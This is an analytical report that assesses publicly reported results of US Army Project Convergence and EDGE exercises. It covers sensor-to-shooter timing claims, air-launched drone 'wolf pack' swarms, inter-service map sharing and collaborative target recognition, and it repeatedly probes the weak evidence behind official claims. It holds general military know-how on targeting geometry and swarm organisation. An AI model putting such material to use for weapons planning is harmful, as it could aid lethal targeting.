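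Whether the extra 50 seconds matter depends on the target. Donaho spoke of targets that are exposed for only 10 or 20 minutes. Breaking Defense reports that forces in the war in Ukraine have to move within seven or eight minutes or come under fire. An enemy gun that stays in place for eight minutes would escape the old chain but be hit by either version of the fast one. A vehicle driving at 36 km/h travels another 500 metres in those 50 seconds. But it also travels 900 metres during the shell's flight, so an ordinary shell aimed at its last known position would probably miss even without the extra delay.

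No published account of the experiments appears to give the time anyone spent on approval. C4ISRNET mentions "a few clicks of the mouse", which describes the effort rather than the time. If the 20-second figure is right and the order followed a person's approval, that person had less than 20 seconds, because the software and the network took up part of that time. In the engagement that Stars and Stripes timed, the commander made the decision and the cannon fired in less than a minute.

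### Later claims, from 2024 to 2026

The boldest later claim concerns PC-C4. Dickstein reports that Alex Miller, by then technology adviser to the Army's chief of staff, told reporters that the time "from a sensor to someone who could affect a target" had at times fallen by "two orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100. That would cut a 20-minute process to 12 seconds and a 5-minute process to 3 seconds. Miller and Coffman declined to give the actual times because they did not want to reveal too much to adversaries.

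Miller's interval ends when the information reaches somebody who could act on it, so it may not include that person's decision. He attributed the reduction to workflows that were "entirely automated". The 20 seconds of 2020 ran until the order, so his claim doesn't show that the Army had improved on that time.

The exercises for Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) produced more numbers. The 4th Infantry Division held the first exercise, Ivy Sting 1, in Colorado in September 2025. Its gunners compared a new program, the Artillery Execution Suite, with AFATDS, which the Army had used since 1995.

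The new program was quicker to set up. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, said in Army Times' *Early drops of new Army command software delight artillerists in drill* (2025) that with it, the gun was ready before the crew had finished digging in the two spades that hold a howitzer steady. Soldier Systems Daily, a military equipment site, puts the time to get a crew "digitally ready" at under 30 seconds. Breaking Defense reports that on a practice day, AFATDS users spent more than two hours on a fault in the way it counted days. These times cover preparing a gun to receive a mission, not any wait for a target afterward.

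Ivy Sting 1 was nevertheless a fairer comparison than anything published about PC20, because the same division used both programs in the same week. *'It's about lethal formations'* (Heininger, 2025) reports that the gunners received the new software on a Sunday night, trained on it the next day and fired with it that afternoon. But they engaged only one target with each program, and neither Heininger nor Breaking Defense gives the two sensor-to-shooter times. The exercise also did not involve choosing among several weapons, and the Army planned to add jamming only in later exercises.

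The 25th Infantry Division ran its own series of exercises in Hawaii with a different version of NGC2. In February 2026 it fired a howitzer in a mission sent digitally from a forward observer to the gun. The Army's caption in Estrada (2026), *In the Pacific, 25th ID Soldiers lead Army's push*, says the prototype "dramatically" shortened the sensor-to-shooter time but gives no figure. One would have been useful, because the mission covered the right interval or close to it. Lockheed Martin's *Surging Ahead with Speed to Meet Next Generation Command and Control* claims a reduction "from minutes to seconds" for a later exercise in the series, but doesn't define where the measurement starts or stops. Lockheed Martin built that version and has an interest in selling it.

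The Pennsylvania National Guard similarly claims that software its infantry tested let soldiers call for fire "in seconds instead of minutes" because they no longer relayed the data by hand. That interval ends when soldiers make the request, before the fire direction centre has acted on it.

PC-C6 produced one clear timing in July 2026, for keeping aircraft and shells out of each other's way. Ballew (2026), in *When Seconds Count*, reports that a well-trained team needed more than 45 minutes for this with the old tools and less than 5 with new software, the Realtime Airspace Management Suite. The old time is more than twice the Army's 2020 baseline of 20 minutes for the entire chain, so the two figures can't describe the same work. Ballew probably means planning the routes of many aircraft across a division's airspace, whereas FIRESTORM at Yuma had to clear the path of a single shot over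 a test range. If a division did have to spend five minutes on airspace before each shot, it would make little difference whether the rest of the chain took 20 seconds or 70.

The Army published no sensor-to-shooter time for PC-C6. An officer quoted in Lee's *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6* (2026) said one aim was to evaluate "how quickly data moves across the network". After the event, the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) announced that NGC2 had shortened the "digital kill chain", letting soldiers deal with more targets in less time. Ellis called the system "functional but not optimized". He also told Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026) that the shared map had helped his division bring fire to bear faster, while some soldiers had trouble with connections and overheating equipment.

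At PC-C5 in 2025, an armoured battalion fought an opposing force with NGC2 and then without it. Brigadier General Michael Kaloostian told Army Times that the battalion had a "decisive advantage" with the system and was roughly equal to its opponents without it. Outcomes like this matter more than times, since the purpose of being fast is to win. But Kaloostian gave no scores or number of battles. The system also helped the battalion with much more than artillery, so we can't tell how much of the advantage came from faster firing.

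### How good is the evidence?

Nobody has published the number of runs behind the 20 seconds. McCarthy told reporters at Yuma that they might have seen "the fourth rep" and should come back after 400. He was speaking loosely, but 400 successful runs would be much stronger evidence of reliability than four. A system that fails half the time has about a 6 per cent chance of succeeding four times in a row, while one that fails just 1 per cent of the time has only about a 2 per cent chance of completing 400 runs without a failure.

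It is also unclear how the Army counted runs that went wrong. The glide bomb that lost its network link on 23 September missed, but it may have received its order to engage very quickly, in which case its sensor-to-shooter time would be very short.

Leaving out interrupted missions can distort the result even more. Suppose eight of ten missions take 20 seconds, but in the other two the network fails and soldiers go back to voice radio, which takes 20 minutes. The typical mission still takes 20 seconds, but the average is 256 seconds, or more than four minutes. A unit under fire might care most about the two slow missions.

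The conditions in 2020 favoured a fast result because the targets were mock-ups and engineers were on hand to fix the code. Fox News describes Army software engineers and scientists monitoring FIRESTORM during the engagements. AFCEA reported in 2021 that soldiers would use FIRESTORM for the first time at PC21, so the people who operated it at Yuma probably knew it better than an ordinary artillery unit would.

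The old process may have been timed under harder conditions. Richardson took his 14-minute average from the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, where soldiers watch an opposing force come down a valley towards them. They are tired, trying not to be seen, and don't know where the enemy will appear. Murray and Hagner do not explain where their 10 to 20 minutes came from. Some of the measured improvement could be due to the difference between a manoeuvre exercise and a rehearsed demonstration. This difference is unlikely to explain most of the improvement, because replacing several conversations with a data message should save minutes under almost any conditions.

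The Army probably has much better data than it has released. Lambert said that more than 300 analysts and data collectors worked at PC21, and the Congressional Research Service counts 900 data collectors. They used system logs and human observers, and stored the results so that analysts could compare years. Each scenario ran for about a week, and the network was deliberately degraded on the Friday. Richardson said only that this "did have an effect". Comparing Thursday's times with Friday's would show how much jamming slows the process, and the Army would face jamming against Russia or China. Magsig said that commanders had received the findings at the secret and top secret levels.

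The Army has formally evaluated the later exercises too. *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, says that the Army Test and Evaluation Command wrote detailed reports after several NGC2 events. One of these, on an Ivy Sting exercise in January and February 2026, found the communications links resilient, though the exercise had not stressed them to full capacity. GAO was examining costs and schedules, and its own report gives no sensor-to-shooter times.

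### What a sound measurement would report

The Army would need to record the time at each step, from the request for information to the assessment of damage, and use the same steps every year. The same soldiers should run similar missions with the old and new systems, in a random order, against targets whose positions they don't know. The results should cover every mission they start, including those they abandon, and show the typical time and the slowest tenth separately for working and jammed networks.

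A useful record would time approval separately, from when the target appears on the person's screen to when that person approves or rejects it, and would note whether an image had arrived by then. It should also count the wrong targets presented and how many of them the person rejected. Without those counts, a team could improve its time just by approving everything.

The Army could reasonably keep some of this secret, because an enemy who knew the total time would know how long it could safely stay in one place. But the Army could release only the time spent on approval, which would reveal much less because an enemy can't work out the total from it.

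## How did air-launched drones work as a team?

At PC20 the small drones worked together mainly as a flying radio network. Rugen told Breaking Defense during the event that his team had flown six ALTIUS-600s at once, covering about 60 km, and would soon fly eight. Defense News reports that the Army launched four from the air and two from trucks for the September demonstration. According to Roque, it then released two more from a Gray Eagle to show that it could. That makes eight launches, but no published account describes all eight drones flying at once.

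In a mesh network, each drone passes on messages for its neighbours, so a message can take any open route. The Army told Janes that the drones extended the network by 61.9 km. It didn't publish their positions, but if the six flew evenly spaced in a line, each would have been about 10 km from the next. If the enemy shot down one in the middle, it would leave a gap of about 20 km. Radios with a range of 25 km could still send messages across the gap, but with a range of only 15 km, the drones beyond it would lose contact until another drone moved into range.

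The small drones could send target data to one another as well as to the cannon and the Gray Eagle, Defense News reports, but the Army didn't explain what a drone did with data it received from another drone. When a drone steered around a suspected missile site, nobody reported whether another one searched the area it had avoided. PC20 therefore demonstrated a useful shared network but gave little evidence that the drones acted as a swarm.

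### Launches from trucks and helicopters in 2021

The Army prepares for Project Convergence with a yearly aviation exercise called EDGE, at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The May 2021 exercise showed how much attention a single drone then needed. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Shows Off Future Warfare At The EDGE* describes First Lieutenant Frankie Whalen of the 82nd Airborne Division getting off a helicopter with a rifle and a tablet. Whalen put the rifle aside, took control of one ALTIUS-600 with a few taps and used it to look for an ambush. He had first seen the equipment less than two weeks earlier and thought it "could be more user-friendly".

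In the same exercise, a crewed reconnaissance jet found an air-defence system, and ALTIUS-600 drones launched from a Gray Eagle located it more precisely. Three larger drones with warheads were meant to attack it. Two hit its command bunker and radar, but a timing problem kept the third from launching.

At PC21 that autumn, the aviation team counted 28 technological "firsts" and shared 19 unclassified ones with reporters. Eight of the 19 involved the small drones, according to Breaking Defense's *Lack of future helo doesn't stop Army's future vertical lift tests* (2021). In three of the eight, soldiers of the 82nd Airborne charged, loaded and launched the drones from light vehicles. Those launches showed that soldiers could handle a drone, which was useful progress because PC20 had relied heavily on scientists, but they did not show whether the drones could cooperate.

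The U.S. Army's *Yuma Proving Ground supports cutting-edge technology testing during PC 21* describes fitting the drones to aircraft as "much more complex" than fitting them to light vehicles. PC21 also included the first autonomous launch of an ALTIUS-600 from a Black Hawk. The helicopter used ALIAS, a system from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that can fly it without a pilot's hands on the controls. Stuart Young, DARPA's manager for the project, told Defense Daily (2021) that "we did this all remotely from an Army interface". So a person still gave the instruction, and "autonomous" probably refers to how the helicopter carried it out.

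The most useful result came in a simulated air assault, in which helicopters carry troops to an objective. A small drone identified a threat on the ground and sent the threat's position to the pilots, who took another route, Breaking Defense reports. Captain Roberta Woronowicz, who commanded a unit in the 82nd's aviation brigade, said the choice of route was the commander's. A false warning would also have diverted the pilots, but the Army didn't publish how often the drones raised false alarms.

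The aviation team also nearly tripled the reach of its airborne network while using fewer aircraft. The team refused to release a figure, but tripling the 2020 reach of 61.9 km would give about 185 km. The ALTIUS-600s may not account for most of the increase. Defense Daily reports that a solar-charged drone, the K-1000P, helped by linking radios that could not otherwise communicate.

The Army had promised to show "autonomous unmanned teams" at Project Convergence 2021 (U.S. Army, 2021). But at the event, Jim Thomson, the aviation team's acting deputy director, still described a swarm launched from helicopters and trucks together as something "you can imagine". Ground robots and quadcopters scouted together there, but none of them were air-launched.

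### From bees to wolves

The Army's early idea of a swarm was a mass of drones with one collective task, which it called a "bee swarm". When the Army tried this in 2021, the drones ran short of radio capacity and overwhelmed the algorithms controlling them, according to FLYING's *Army Drone Test Evolves from 'Bee Swarms' to 'Wolf Packs'* (2022), which credits Aviation Week.

A simple count shows why large groups get into trouble. If each of n drones sends an update to every other, the group sends

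n × (n − 1)

messages in each round. Seven drones send 42 and 28 drones send 756. If the 28 split into four groups of seven that each keep to themselves, they send 4 × 42 = 168. Real networks save capacity by broadcasting one message to many receivers, so the growth is usually less steep. Still, smaller groups with separate jobs need less talk.

Rugen's alternative was the wolf pack. He explained it in Army Times' *Release the hounds* (2022), a few weeks before the next EDGE exercise. An "alpha" runs the pack, each wolf has a duty, and the duties have an order of importance. If the pack loses one wolf, another takes over its duty. Rugen listed some of the behaviours that the Army planned to demonstrate:

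- detecting, identifying, locating and reporting targets
- searching cooperatively, using algorithms and set patterns
- electronic warfare
- navigating without GPS

The rest were classified.

Locating a radar shows what a team can do that one drone can't do as quickly. A drone that picks up a radar signal may learn only its direction. With a second drone elsewhere, the two directions cross at the radar. If the first drone's direction is wrong by a small angle e (in radians), the crossing point moves by about

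error = r × e / sin γ

where r is the distance from that drone to the radar and γ is the angle at which the two lines cross. With an error of one degree at 20 km, the point moves about 350 metres if the lines cross at a right angle. If they cross at only 10 degrees, it moves about 2 km. This is general geometry and not the Army's published method, but it explains why the drones should spread out before measuring.

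The teaming software came from an Army research programme called Advanced Teaming. The Aviation Development Directorate's *Advanced Teaming Demonstration Program Description* (2018) set the goal of having crewed and uncrewed aircraft carry out missions "with minimal human intervention". The directorate asked companies for four kinds of software: one to turn a person's instructions into directions for the aircraft, one to plan and monitor the mission and change the plan when necessary, one to run each aircraft's flight and sensors, and one to combine what the aircraft saw into a shared picture.

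Replacing a lost drone depends mostly on the planning software. The software has to detect that a drone has stopped communicating, determine whether it is lost or just out of contact, choose a replacement, and reassign the replacement's old job if that job still matters. If the software wrongly treats an out-of-contact drone as lost, two drones could end up doing the same job when the first one regains contact.

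The replacement also needs the right equipment. The War Zone's *Army To Test Its Biggest Interactive Drone Swarm Ever Over Utah* (2022) describes dividing sensors, jammers and warheads among the drones so that each can be smaller and cheaper. But a drone that carries only a camera can't replace a jammer. If each drone has a 10 per cent chance of being lost, a pack with one jammer has a 10 per cent chance of ending up with none. A second jammer cuts this to 1 per cent if the losses are independent, but takes a place that another sensor or warhead could use.

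### EDGE22 and the four waves

The Army tried the wolf pack at EDGE22, from 25 April to 13 May 2022. The exercise was a lead-in to PC22, though people often describe it as a Project Convergence event. The Watch, a US military publication, calls EDGE a "prelude" to Project Convergence. More than 23 American defence organisations and seven allied countries took part, and the scenario was a river crossing in Europe.

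The drones' job was to clear the way for helicopters carrying troops. Tolson (2022), in *Interoperability key to successful EDGE22, future conflicts*, gives each wave a role:

1. The first looks for threats and reports them.
2. The second adds more drones to overwhelm the enemy's defences.
3. The third attacks targets or helps long-range weapons to attack them.
4. The fourth checks the damage.

The aviation team called the tactic "stimulate, hunt, kill and assess". "Stimulate" presumably means provoking an air-defence crew into switching on a radar so that the drones can locate it. The four steps don't exactly match Tolson's four waves, because Tolson puts the search before the wave that overwhelms the defences. Jeffrey Langhout, who directed the Army's Aviation and Missile Center, gave Breaking Defense (2022) a simpler version in which one wave searches, the next strikes, and another checks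 whether to strike again.

The final check matters because the helicopters come next. If a strike destroys a missile launcher 80 per cent of the time, helicopters that follow at once face a 20 per cent chance that the launcher still works. If a drone looks first and the Army strikes a second time if necessary, the chance falls to 4 per cent. Striking twice every time would also give 4 per cent, but would use two weapons per target instead of an average of 1.2. The comparison assumes that the drone can always tell a destroyed launcher from a damaged one, which is probably optimistic.

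### How many drones flew, and what they hit

The War Zone's *28-Drone Swarm Just Led The Way For A Simulated Air Assault Mission* (2022) reports four waves of seven ALTIUS-600s. FLYING also lists Coyotes, small Raytheon drones that the Army had planned to include.

The total of 28 covers several swarms, each of at most seven drones, according to Tolson and Popular Science's *The Army is testing out 'wolfpacks' of swarming drones*. When The War Zone asked about problems, the aviation team's spokesperson said that adjustments had let it "eventually launch and execute a seven-ship wave". This wording suggests that seven was difficult to reach, and some waves may have been smaller.

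Seven is also only one more than the six that flew together at PC20. The waves could have overlapped, since an ALTIUS-600 can fly for at least four hours, but the accounts don't give the largest number in the air at one time. The Army called this its largest swarm of air-launched effects. The record applies only to air-launched drones, since the Army had flown 40 quadcopters together at Fort Irwin in 2019.

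The main advance at EDGE22 was how the Army organised the drones. The War Zone reports that the drones sent what they found to a Black Hawk, ground troops and later waves. A later wave could start with this target information instead of searching from the beginning. It isn't clear whether the later drones used the information by themselves or the operator read it and gave them new tasks.

The strikes were simulated. Rugen had said beforehand that the pack would include "lethal effects", but The War Zone describes simulated enemy positions and says that every drone carried reconnaissance equipment. A Black Hawk did fire a real Hellfire from a new launcher during the exercise, but in a separate test. If nothing hit the pack's targets, the fourth wave had no real damage to assess, so it could practise flying to the right place and sending back a picture, but not the harder task of judging whether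 a target still worked. The U.S. Army's *Seeing Further, Striking Deeper* reports that by PC-C6 in 2026 the Army had a small team in which two drones found a target and a third struck it.

### What "one operator" means

The Aviation and Missile Center announced that one operator had controlled the drones, and that the same operations "would have required 3-4 people" a year earlier. If that figure refers to one wave of seven drones, each person would have handled about two. Popular Science instead compares the one operator with seven remote pilots, which makes the reduction in operators look about twice as large.

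The Army's comparison seems to be an estimate, since no account describes three or four people doing the same mission in 2021, or gives the time or number of mistakes for either arrangement. Having one operator control several drones also wasn't new. Nick Alley, chief executive of the ALTIUS maker Area-I, told Inside Unmanned Systems that one operator had flown four ALTIUS-600s from a Black Hawk before the company designed its larger model, which it announced in 2021. The claim may still be fair, because the drones' tasks at EDGE22 were probably more complicated.

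Alley, the chief executive, flew four of his company's drones in formation at EDGE22, moving them from a diagonal line on one side to the other and then into a V. His engineers had written the algorithms in about two and a half weeks. He chose the formations, and the software presumably worked out where each drone should go. His flight is a poor guide to how a tired lieutenant would do. Army Times reports that one soldier at EDGE21 learned to control a drone and its sensors from a tablet in less than an hour, but the soldier was controlling just one drone.

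The operator's location is also a little unclear. Tolson places one pilot on the ground. The War Zone was told that a stand-in for the Army's planned scout helicopter controlled the swarm, and that an uncrewed Gray Eagle sometimes served as the stand-in. Both accounts can be true if the operator sat on the ground and sent commands through the Gray Eagle.

One operator is also not a crew of one. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a team that took part in OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarms of small air and ground vehicles. Over five large field experiments, the team settled on five human roles:

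| Role | Work |
|---|---|
| Swarm commander | Follows the situation but does not directly command the swarm |
| Swarm operator | Turns the mission plan into tactics for the swarm and reports what it finds |
| Swarm health engineer | Monitors the network and the condition of each vehicle |
| Field operations officer | Part of the team in the field |
| Field support personnel | Part of the team in the field |

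When one vehicle had a problem, the operator could ask the health engineer to investigate or to command it individually. The Army's pack used different aircraft and may have needed fewer people, but soldiers of the 82nd Airborne still had to launch it, and engineers worked beside them. Going from four operators to one is a useful saving of three people, but they make up a smaller share of the whole crew than of the operators alone.

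### Which decisions the drones made

The words "autonomous" and "collaborative" cover everything from holding a position in formation to choosing a target. Sorting the reported behaviours by who made the decision gives a more modest picture:

| Behaviour | Event | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a reported danger | PC20 | The drone chose a new route; the warning came from elsewhere |
| Relaying messages | PC20, PC21 | The network, automatically |
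| Launching from an autonomous helicopter | PC21 | A person gave the command remotely |
| Changing an air assault's route | PC21 | The aircrew, after a drone's warning |
| Flying in formation | EDGE22 | The operator chose the shape; software probably placed the drones |
| Dividing the mission into waves | EDGE22 | The Army, in advance |
| Dividing a search within a wave | EDGE22 | Not published |
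| Replacing a lost drone | Described before EDGE22 | No published example |
| Choosing a target to strike | EDGE22, simulated | Not published |

Breaking Defense calls EDGE22 the first live flight of drones "programmed" with wolf-pack tactics. Programmed drones can still make some choices. For example, an engineer might write a rule that the nearest drone investigates a signal, and the drones would work out which one is nearest. The fixed order of the four waves doesn't establish that the drones made such choices, because an operator could launch four groups in turn on prepared routes and it would look much the same from the ground.

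The aviation team's spokesperson credited the Advanced Teaming software with "team-based mission execution" and said it reduced the crew's workload. One person would have struggled to steer seven drones separately, so the software must have done much of the flying. Mönch's *Largest Swarm To Date Shows Advanced Collaborative Behaviours* reports that the ALTIUS-600s also carried out a "coordinated" mission to detect, identify, locate and report. That article closely follows the maker's claims and doesn't explain how the drones divided the work.

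Of the main features, the drones' ability to take over each other's roles has the weakest evidence. Rugen described it before the exercise, but he also said the Army wanted to understand "how we need to fill in the gaps" when drones drop out, which sounds like a problem it was still studying. The Army could have tested this by switching off one drone without telling the operator and timing how long the others took to cover its job, but if it did, it hasn't published the result.

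The accounts also leave out how the drones performed under jamming, how often their reports were wrong, and who would have approved a real strike by the pack. FLYING reported that 45 evaluators were analysing the tests and expected results later that summer. Those results don't appear to be public, and the Army may know considerably more than it has said because some of the behaviours are classified.

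### Drone swarms at PC22

EDGE22 was supposed to feed into PC22 that autumn, and The War Zone thought PC22 might include an even larger swarm. In *Project Convergence 2022 to demonstrate futuristic joint, multinational warfighting technologies* (2022), the U.S. Army invited reporters to Fort Irwin to meet experts on drone swarms from DARPA and allied countries. Afterwards, Thompson (2022), in *Connectivity, data management drive future warfighting advantages*, listed drone swarms among the systems at the event, but gave no numbers and didn't say what the swarms did or whether aircraft launched them. Thompson's earlier round-up of PC22 doesn't describe an air-launched swarm either.

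Rugen provided the most detail in February 2023, when he told an audience that small drones at PC22 were "launched from wherever we wanted". C4ISRNET reports that the Army tested air-launched and ground-launched drones at the same time. Rugen credited a common launcher that fits different vehicles and said he was happy with the trials, but he did not say how many drones flew together or whether any took over another's job.

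There is good evidence that the Army launched small drones from both air and ground at PC22, but none that it repeated the four-wave wolf pack there. It may have done so without describing it publicly. A larger pack would also have been harder to fit into airspace that other aircraft and shells need. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes a complaint at PC22 that the services still managed airspace with an "industrial age approach", and that clearing the skies could take hours.

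## What changed when more services, sensors and soldiers joined between 2021 and 2025?

In 2020 the Army made six working connections between a sensor and a weapon. In 2021 it made 27, using 15 types of sensor and 19 "shooters", its word for anything that can attack a target, according to Breaking Defense. Other services brought 35 of the 110 technologies.

The Army wanted any sensor to be able to pass a target to the best available shooter. With 15 types of sensor and 19 shooters, 285 pairs were possible. If each connection joined one type of sensor to one shooter, the Army had connected fewer than a tenth of these pairs, and the average shooter could take targets from about 1.4 types of sensor. Many shooters therefore probably had no second source of targets if the first failed.

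Most of what reporters wrote about PC21 came from officers. Breaking Defense's reporter watched a helicopter launch a drone in October, but the Army gave no live demonstrations on the main press day in November.

### Four screens instead of one

The shared map took three weeks, two more than planned. The Army had expected it to be the easy part, and Magsig called it the "warmup pitch" in the think-tank discussion after PC21. Murray told reporters that a commander who wanted to see what all the services could see would still need four different screens.

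The services normally share their maps through a system that follows the hierarchy of headquarters. Magsig's team assumed that an enemy had damaged this system, and tried to get the lower headquarters of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps to exchange maps directly. Some graphics arrived upside down or mirrored. In Magsig's example, a box the Navy drew in green turned red on the Army's map, which gave it a very different meaning. Such errors are dangerous because the map still looks complete.

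Services using the same message format could still mean different things by it. Colonel Andre Abadie, who helped lead the planning, said in Defense One's *What Worked, What Didn't at Army’s Second Connect-Everything Experiment* (2021) that the Navy, Marines and Army each used the standard messages in their own way. The Joint Staff, which works for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent a team to Yuma to go through the messages with the operators. Its suggestions included adding three fields.

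The number of formats made this worse. Taking Magsig's lower count of 24, a separate two-way translator for every pair would mean

24 × 23 / 2 = 276

translators. If every system translated to and from one common format, 24 would be enough, but any detail without a field in the common format would disappear on the way. Richardson thought it too expensive to rebuild the old systems. He wanted translators for those and a single standard for new ones.

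The officials gave different reasons for the difficulty. Murray blamed processes and procedures, such as rules on when to display what, and said he didn't think technology was the problem. Lambert listed firewalls, translation errors and conflicting data standards. They may have been describing two stages of the same problem, since the services have to agree on what a green box means before anyone can write the agreement into software. Magsig guessed that the maps were "about 95 percent" integrated by the end. He didn't say what he was counting, and it matters a lot whether the missing 5 percent was supply routes or target positions.

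Delay was a separate problem. Abadie told Breaking Defense that in a missile-defence scenario, data took so long to pass between the services' sensors that commanders didn't have an accurate position for the incoming missile. If one service's report is one second old and another's is three seconds old, a missile flying at 2 km per second will appear in two places 4 km apart, and software might count it as two missiles. A truck driving at 36 km/h will appear in two places only 20 metres apart, so a map can be accurate enough for shooting at trucks but useless for shooting at missiles.

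### Why a still picture was often enough

On some days at PC21, automatic position reports filled most of the network. Each report was tiny, but Magsig said they arrived hundreds of times a second, and Rugen complained of equipment that kept reporting "here I am, here I am".

In a hypothetical network, 1,000 vehicles that each send a 1,000-bit position report every second use a million bits per second. Reporting every 30 seconds cuts that to about 33,000, but a vehicle driving at 36 km/h then covers 300 metres between reports, and gunners rely on these reports to avoid hitting their own side. It would make more sense for parked vehicles to report rarely and moving ones often.

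Video caused the opposite problem, because a few senders were sending very large messages. In the simulated air assault, the Army shared stabilised video between aircraft and soldiers' augmented-reality goggles for the first time. Travis Thompson, deputy director of the Army team responsible for soldiers' equipment, told Breaking Defense that a still picture often "did the exact same thing" as video and could be sent at a higher resolution.

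Half a minute of video at 2 million bits per second comes to 60 million bits, while a good still image might need 4 million. Over a busy link with half a million bits per second to spare, the still takes 8 seconds to send and the video two minutes. A still can be enough to tell a tank from a lorry, but it can't show which way a vehicle is moving or that people are walking towards it.

In another experiment, a small drone connected the aviation team's equipment to that of the ground vehicles. Some of the equipment sent far more data than anyone needed, which Colonel Eric Van Den Bosch of the Army's network team called "oversharing". The aviation team had learned to send small packages of target data automatically, though its deputy director said the pictures were grainy at first because so many others were using the network.

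The Army also expanded the network. Richardson said the mesh network extended a division commander's reach by more than 150 km. Van Den Bosch said low-orbit satellites covered Yuma nearly all day, up from a few minutes at a time in 2020. But a larger network has more senders, and Van Den Bosch told Defense One that making a radio signal harder to jam can reduce its range or capacity.

One proposed remedy was to let software choose what to send. Rainmaker, the Army's program for moving data between different systems, combined Army and Air Force data at PC21. Lieutenant Colonel Stephen Kirchhoff, the lead network planner, hoped that AI could later help Rainmaker set priorities, so that a division commander would hear about an important target but not the position of every team leader. If the software ranked a target too low, the commander would not know to ask about it.

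### How one sensor asked another to confirm a tank

In 2020, soldiers gave robotic vehicles a list of points to drive to. At PC21, soldiers gave them an area to search and the type of target to look for. Four robotic combat vehicles searched on the ground while four small quadcopters searched from above, and the two groups communicated and coordinated the mission. Abadie told Breaking Defense that the vehicles decided how to cover the area and how to report threats to the command post. According to Richardson, the vehicles drove off-road, avoided obstacles and worked together without soldiers controlling them.

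Abadie called this "collaborative sensing". Target recognition software on one machine marks an object as an enemy tank. The machine then queries a drone overhead, and perhaps another vehicle at a different angle, to check whether their sensors also detect a tank. This is closer to a swarm than anything the Army had reported from PC20, because what one machine finds changes what another one looks at.

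A second opinion can help a great deal. Suppose one in ten vehicles in the area is an enemy tank. The software recognises 90 per cent of the tanks but also mistakes 10 per cent of the other vehicles for tanks. If the sensors make their mistakes independently, and the system reports a tank only when all of them agree, the results are:

| Sensors that must agree | Chance that a reported tank is real | Real tanks missed |
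|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 10% |
| Two | 90% | 19% |
| Three | about 99% | about 27% |

With one sensor, half the reports are wrong, because vehicles that could be mistaken for tanks far outnumber the tanks. A second sensor removes most of the false reports, but the system also misses nearly twice as many real tanks.

This depends on the sensors making different mistakes. A drone can see over a wall that blocks a ground robot's view, so a second angle helps when part of the vehicle is hidden. It helps less if both machines run software trained on the same images and a good decoy fools that software from any side. If every sensor makes the same mistakes, three that agree are no more reliable than one, and half the reports are still wrong.

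The second sensor also has to look at the right object. If the position the first robot reports for the tank is off by 50 metres and a similar vehicle is parked 30 metres from the tank, the drone might check that vehicle instead.

Nobody has published how often the sensors at Yuma disagreed, or how often they agreed and were wrong. Lambert said that soldiers rewrote the recognition algorithms between runs after false classifications. Being able to do this in the field is useful, but the rewrites also suggest that the software needed correcting for the particular location, as Coffman had found in 2020.

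Accounts of the equipment differ too. Defense One also reports four ground robots, but with two tethered drones instead of four quadcopters. A tethered drone is attached to its vehicle by a cable, so it works like a tall mast and can't fly round to see the far side of a target. The two outlets may have been describing different runs.

Defense One reports that the robots scouted with "virtually no human control". But *AI-enabled ground combat vehicles demonstrate agility and synergy at PC21* (Thompson, 2021) describes the recognition system as sending pictures of detected targets to a command centre, where people decided what to do about them.

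The robots also relied on GPS, which an enemy can jam, and on lidar, which measures distances with a laser that an enemy can detect. "It lights me up like a Christmas tree," Abadie said of lidar. The Army had shown that the machines could divide up a search, but not yet with sensors it would want to use in a war.

### From a soldier's drone to a tank

Lieutenant Colonel David Olsen, operations officer for the Army's combat-vehicle team, told Breaking Defense about a simpler handover. Soldiers on foot used a small drone to identify an enemy tank. They judged that their own weapons couldn't destroy it, so they sent its position over the network to a friendly tank that could.

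Here people identified the target and decided whom to ask. The drone let them look without walking into the tank's view, and with the network nobody had to read out coordinates over the radio. The experiment also tested a shared network more usefully than a link arranged in advance would have, because the soldiers learned that they needed the tank only after seeing the target. However, Olsen was praising his own team's experiment, and he didn't report how long the handover took or whether the tank's crew looked at the drone's pictures before engaging.

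### Allied targets at PC22

British and Australian forces took part for the first time in 2022. The aim was for each country to be able to attack targets found by another country's sensors. *Massing all combat power at one time* (Heininger, 2022) reports that Captain Joseph McClain, a network engineer with the 82nd Airborne, wanted to stop "playing the classic telephone game". Leaders told Heininger that the allies also needed enough trust to shoot based on another nation's data. Coordinates alone are a poor basis for that trust, because the receiving country would also want to know how old and how accurate the position is, and whether a person or a program identified the target.

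In the best example, US sensors found a target and the network sent the information across the Pacific to Australia, where it led to a live-fire mission. Brigadier General Warren Gould of the Australian Army called this "an outstanding first for us" in Breaking Defense's *How Project Convergence is informing British, Australian military modernization* (2022), and said people were in the loop.

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) also reported, in *UK scientists support British Army in US experiment in California*, that decision-makers from one nation were able to engage targets observed by other nations' sensors. British and American soldiers could see their drones, their ground robots and each other's positions on a single wearable device.

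Bombardier Nicola Hardy, a British artillery soldier, told Thompson that the two countries could "send missions both ways". Sergeant First Class Chad Paul worked with the Australians on what Thompson calls simulated fires, so at least part of the allied work ended without a real shot. These accounts all agree that the links worked, but none gives the number of missions or how many failed.

Drones supplied some of the target data. An Army handout for reporters lists an Australian "collaborative drone swarm" whose AI software sent target data to FIRESTORM, but doesn't give the number of drones or explain how they divided the work. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a swarm quietly approached a group of observers at Fort Irwin, ready to land and box in an opposing force, but doesn't identify the swarm's owner. Swarms from all three countries seem not to have exchanged data directly until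 later. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* presents this exchange as the main achievement of AWE26, a British experiment in 2026.

Dstl also tried sharing the recognition software. British and American specialists sat together during the trial and retrained AI models to recognise enemy vehicles, using video from both countries' aircraft and vehicles. This should make the software less dependent on one country's cameras, but it could also give both countries the same blind spots. A British sensor would then be a weaker check on an American one.

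An officer told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Air Force systems could send a request for fire directly to Army machines, but received no confirmation that it had arrived and no indication of when the Army would act on it. The Air Force therefore couldn't tell whether anyone was going to clear the airspace for the shot. Staff solved this by messaging each other in a secure chat.

In an ordinary call for fire, the receiver reads the request back, so the sender knows it arrived. The engineers had automated the request but not this reply, so sending a request in a tenth of a second saved no time if somebody then had to ask whether it had arrived.

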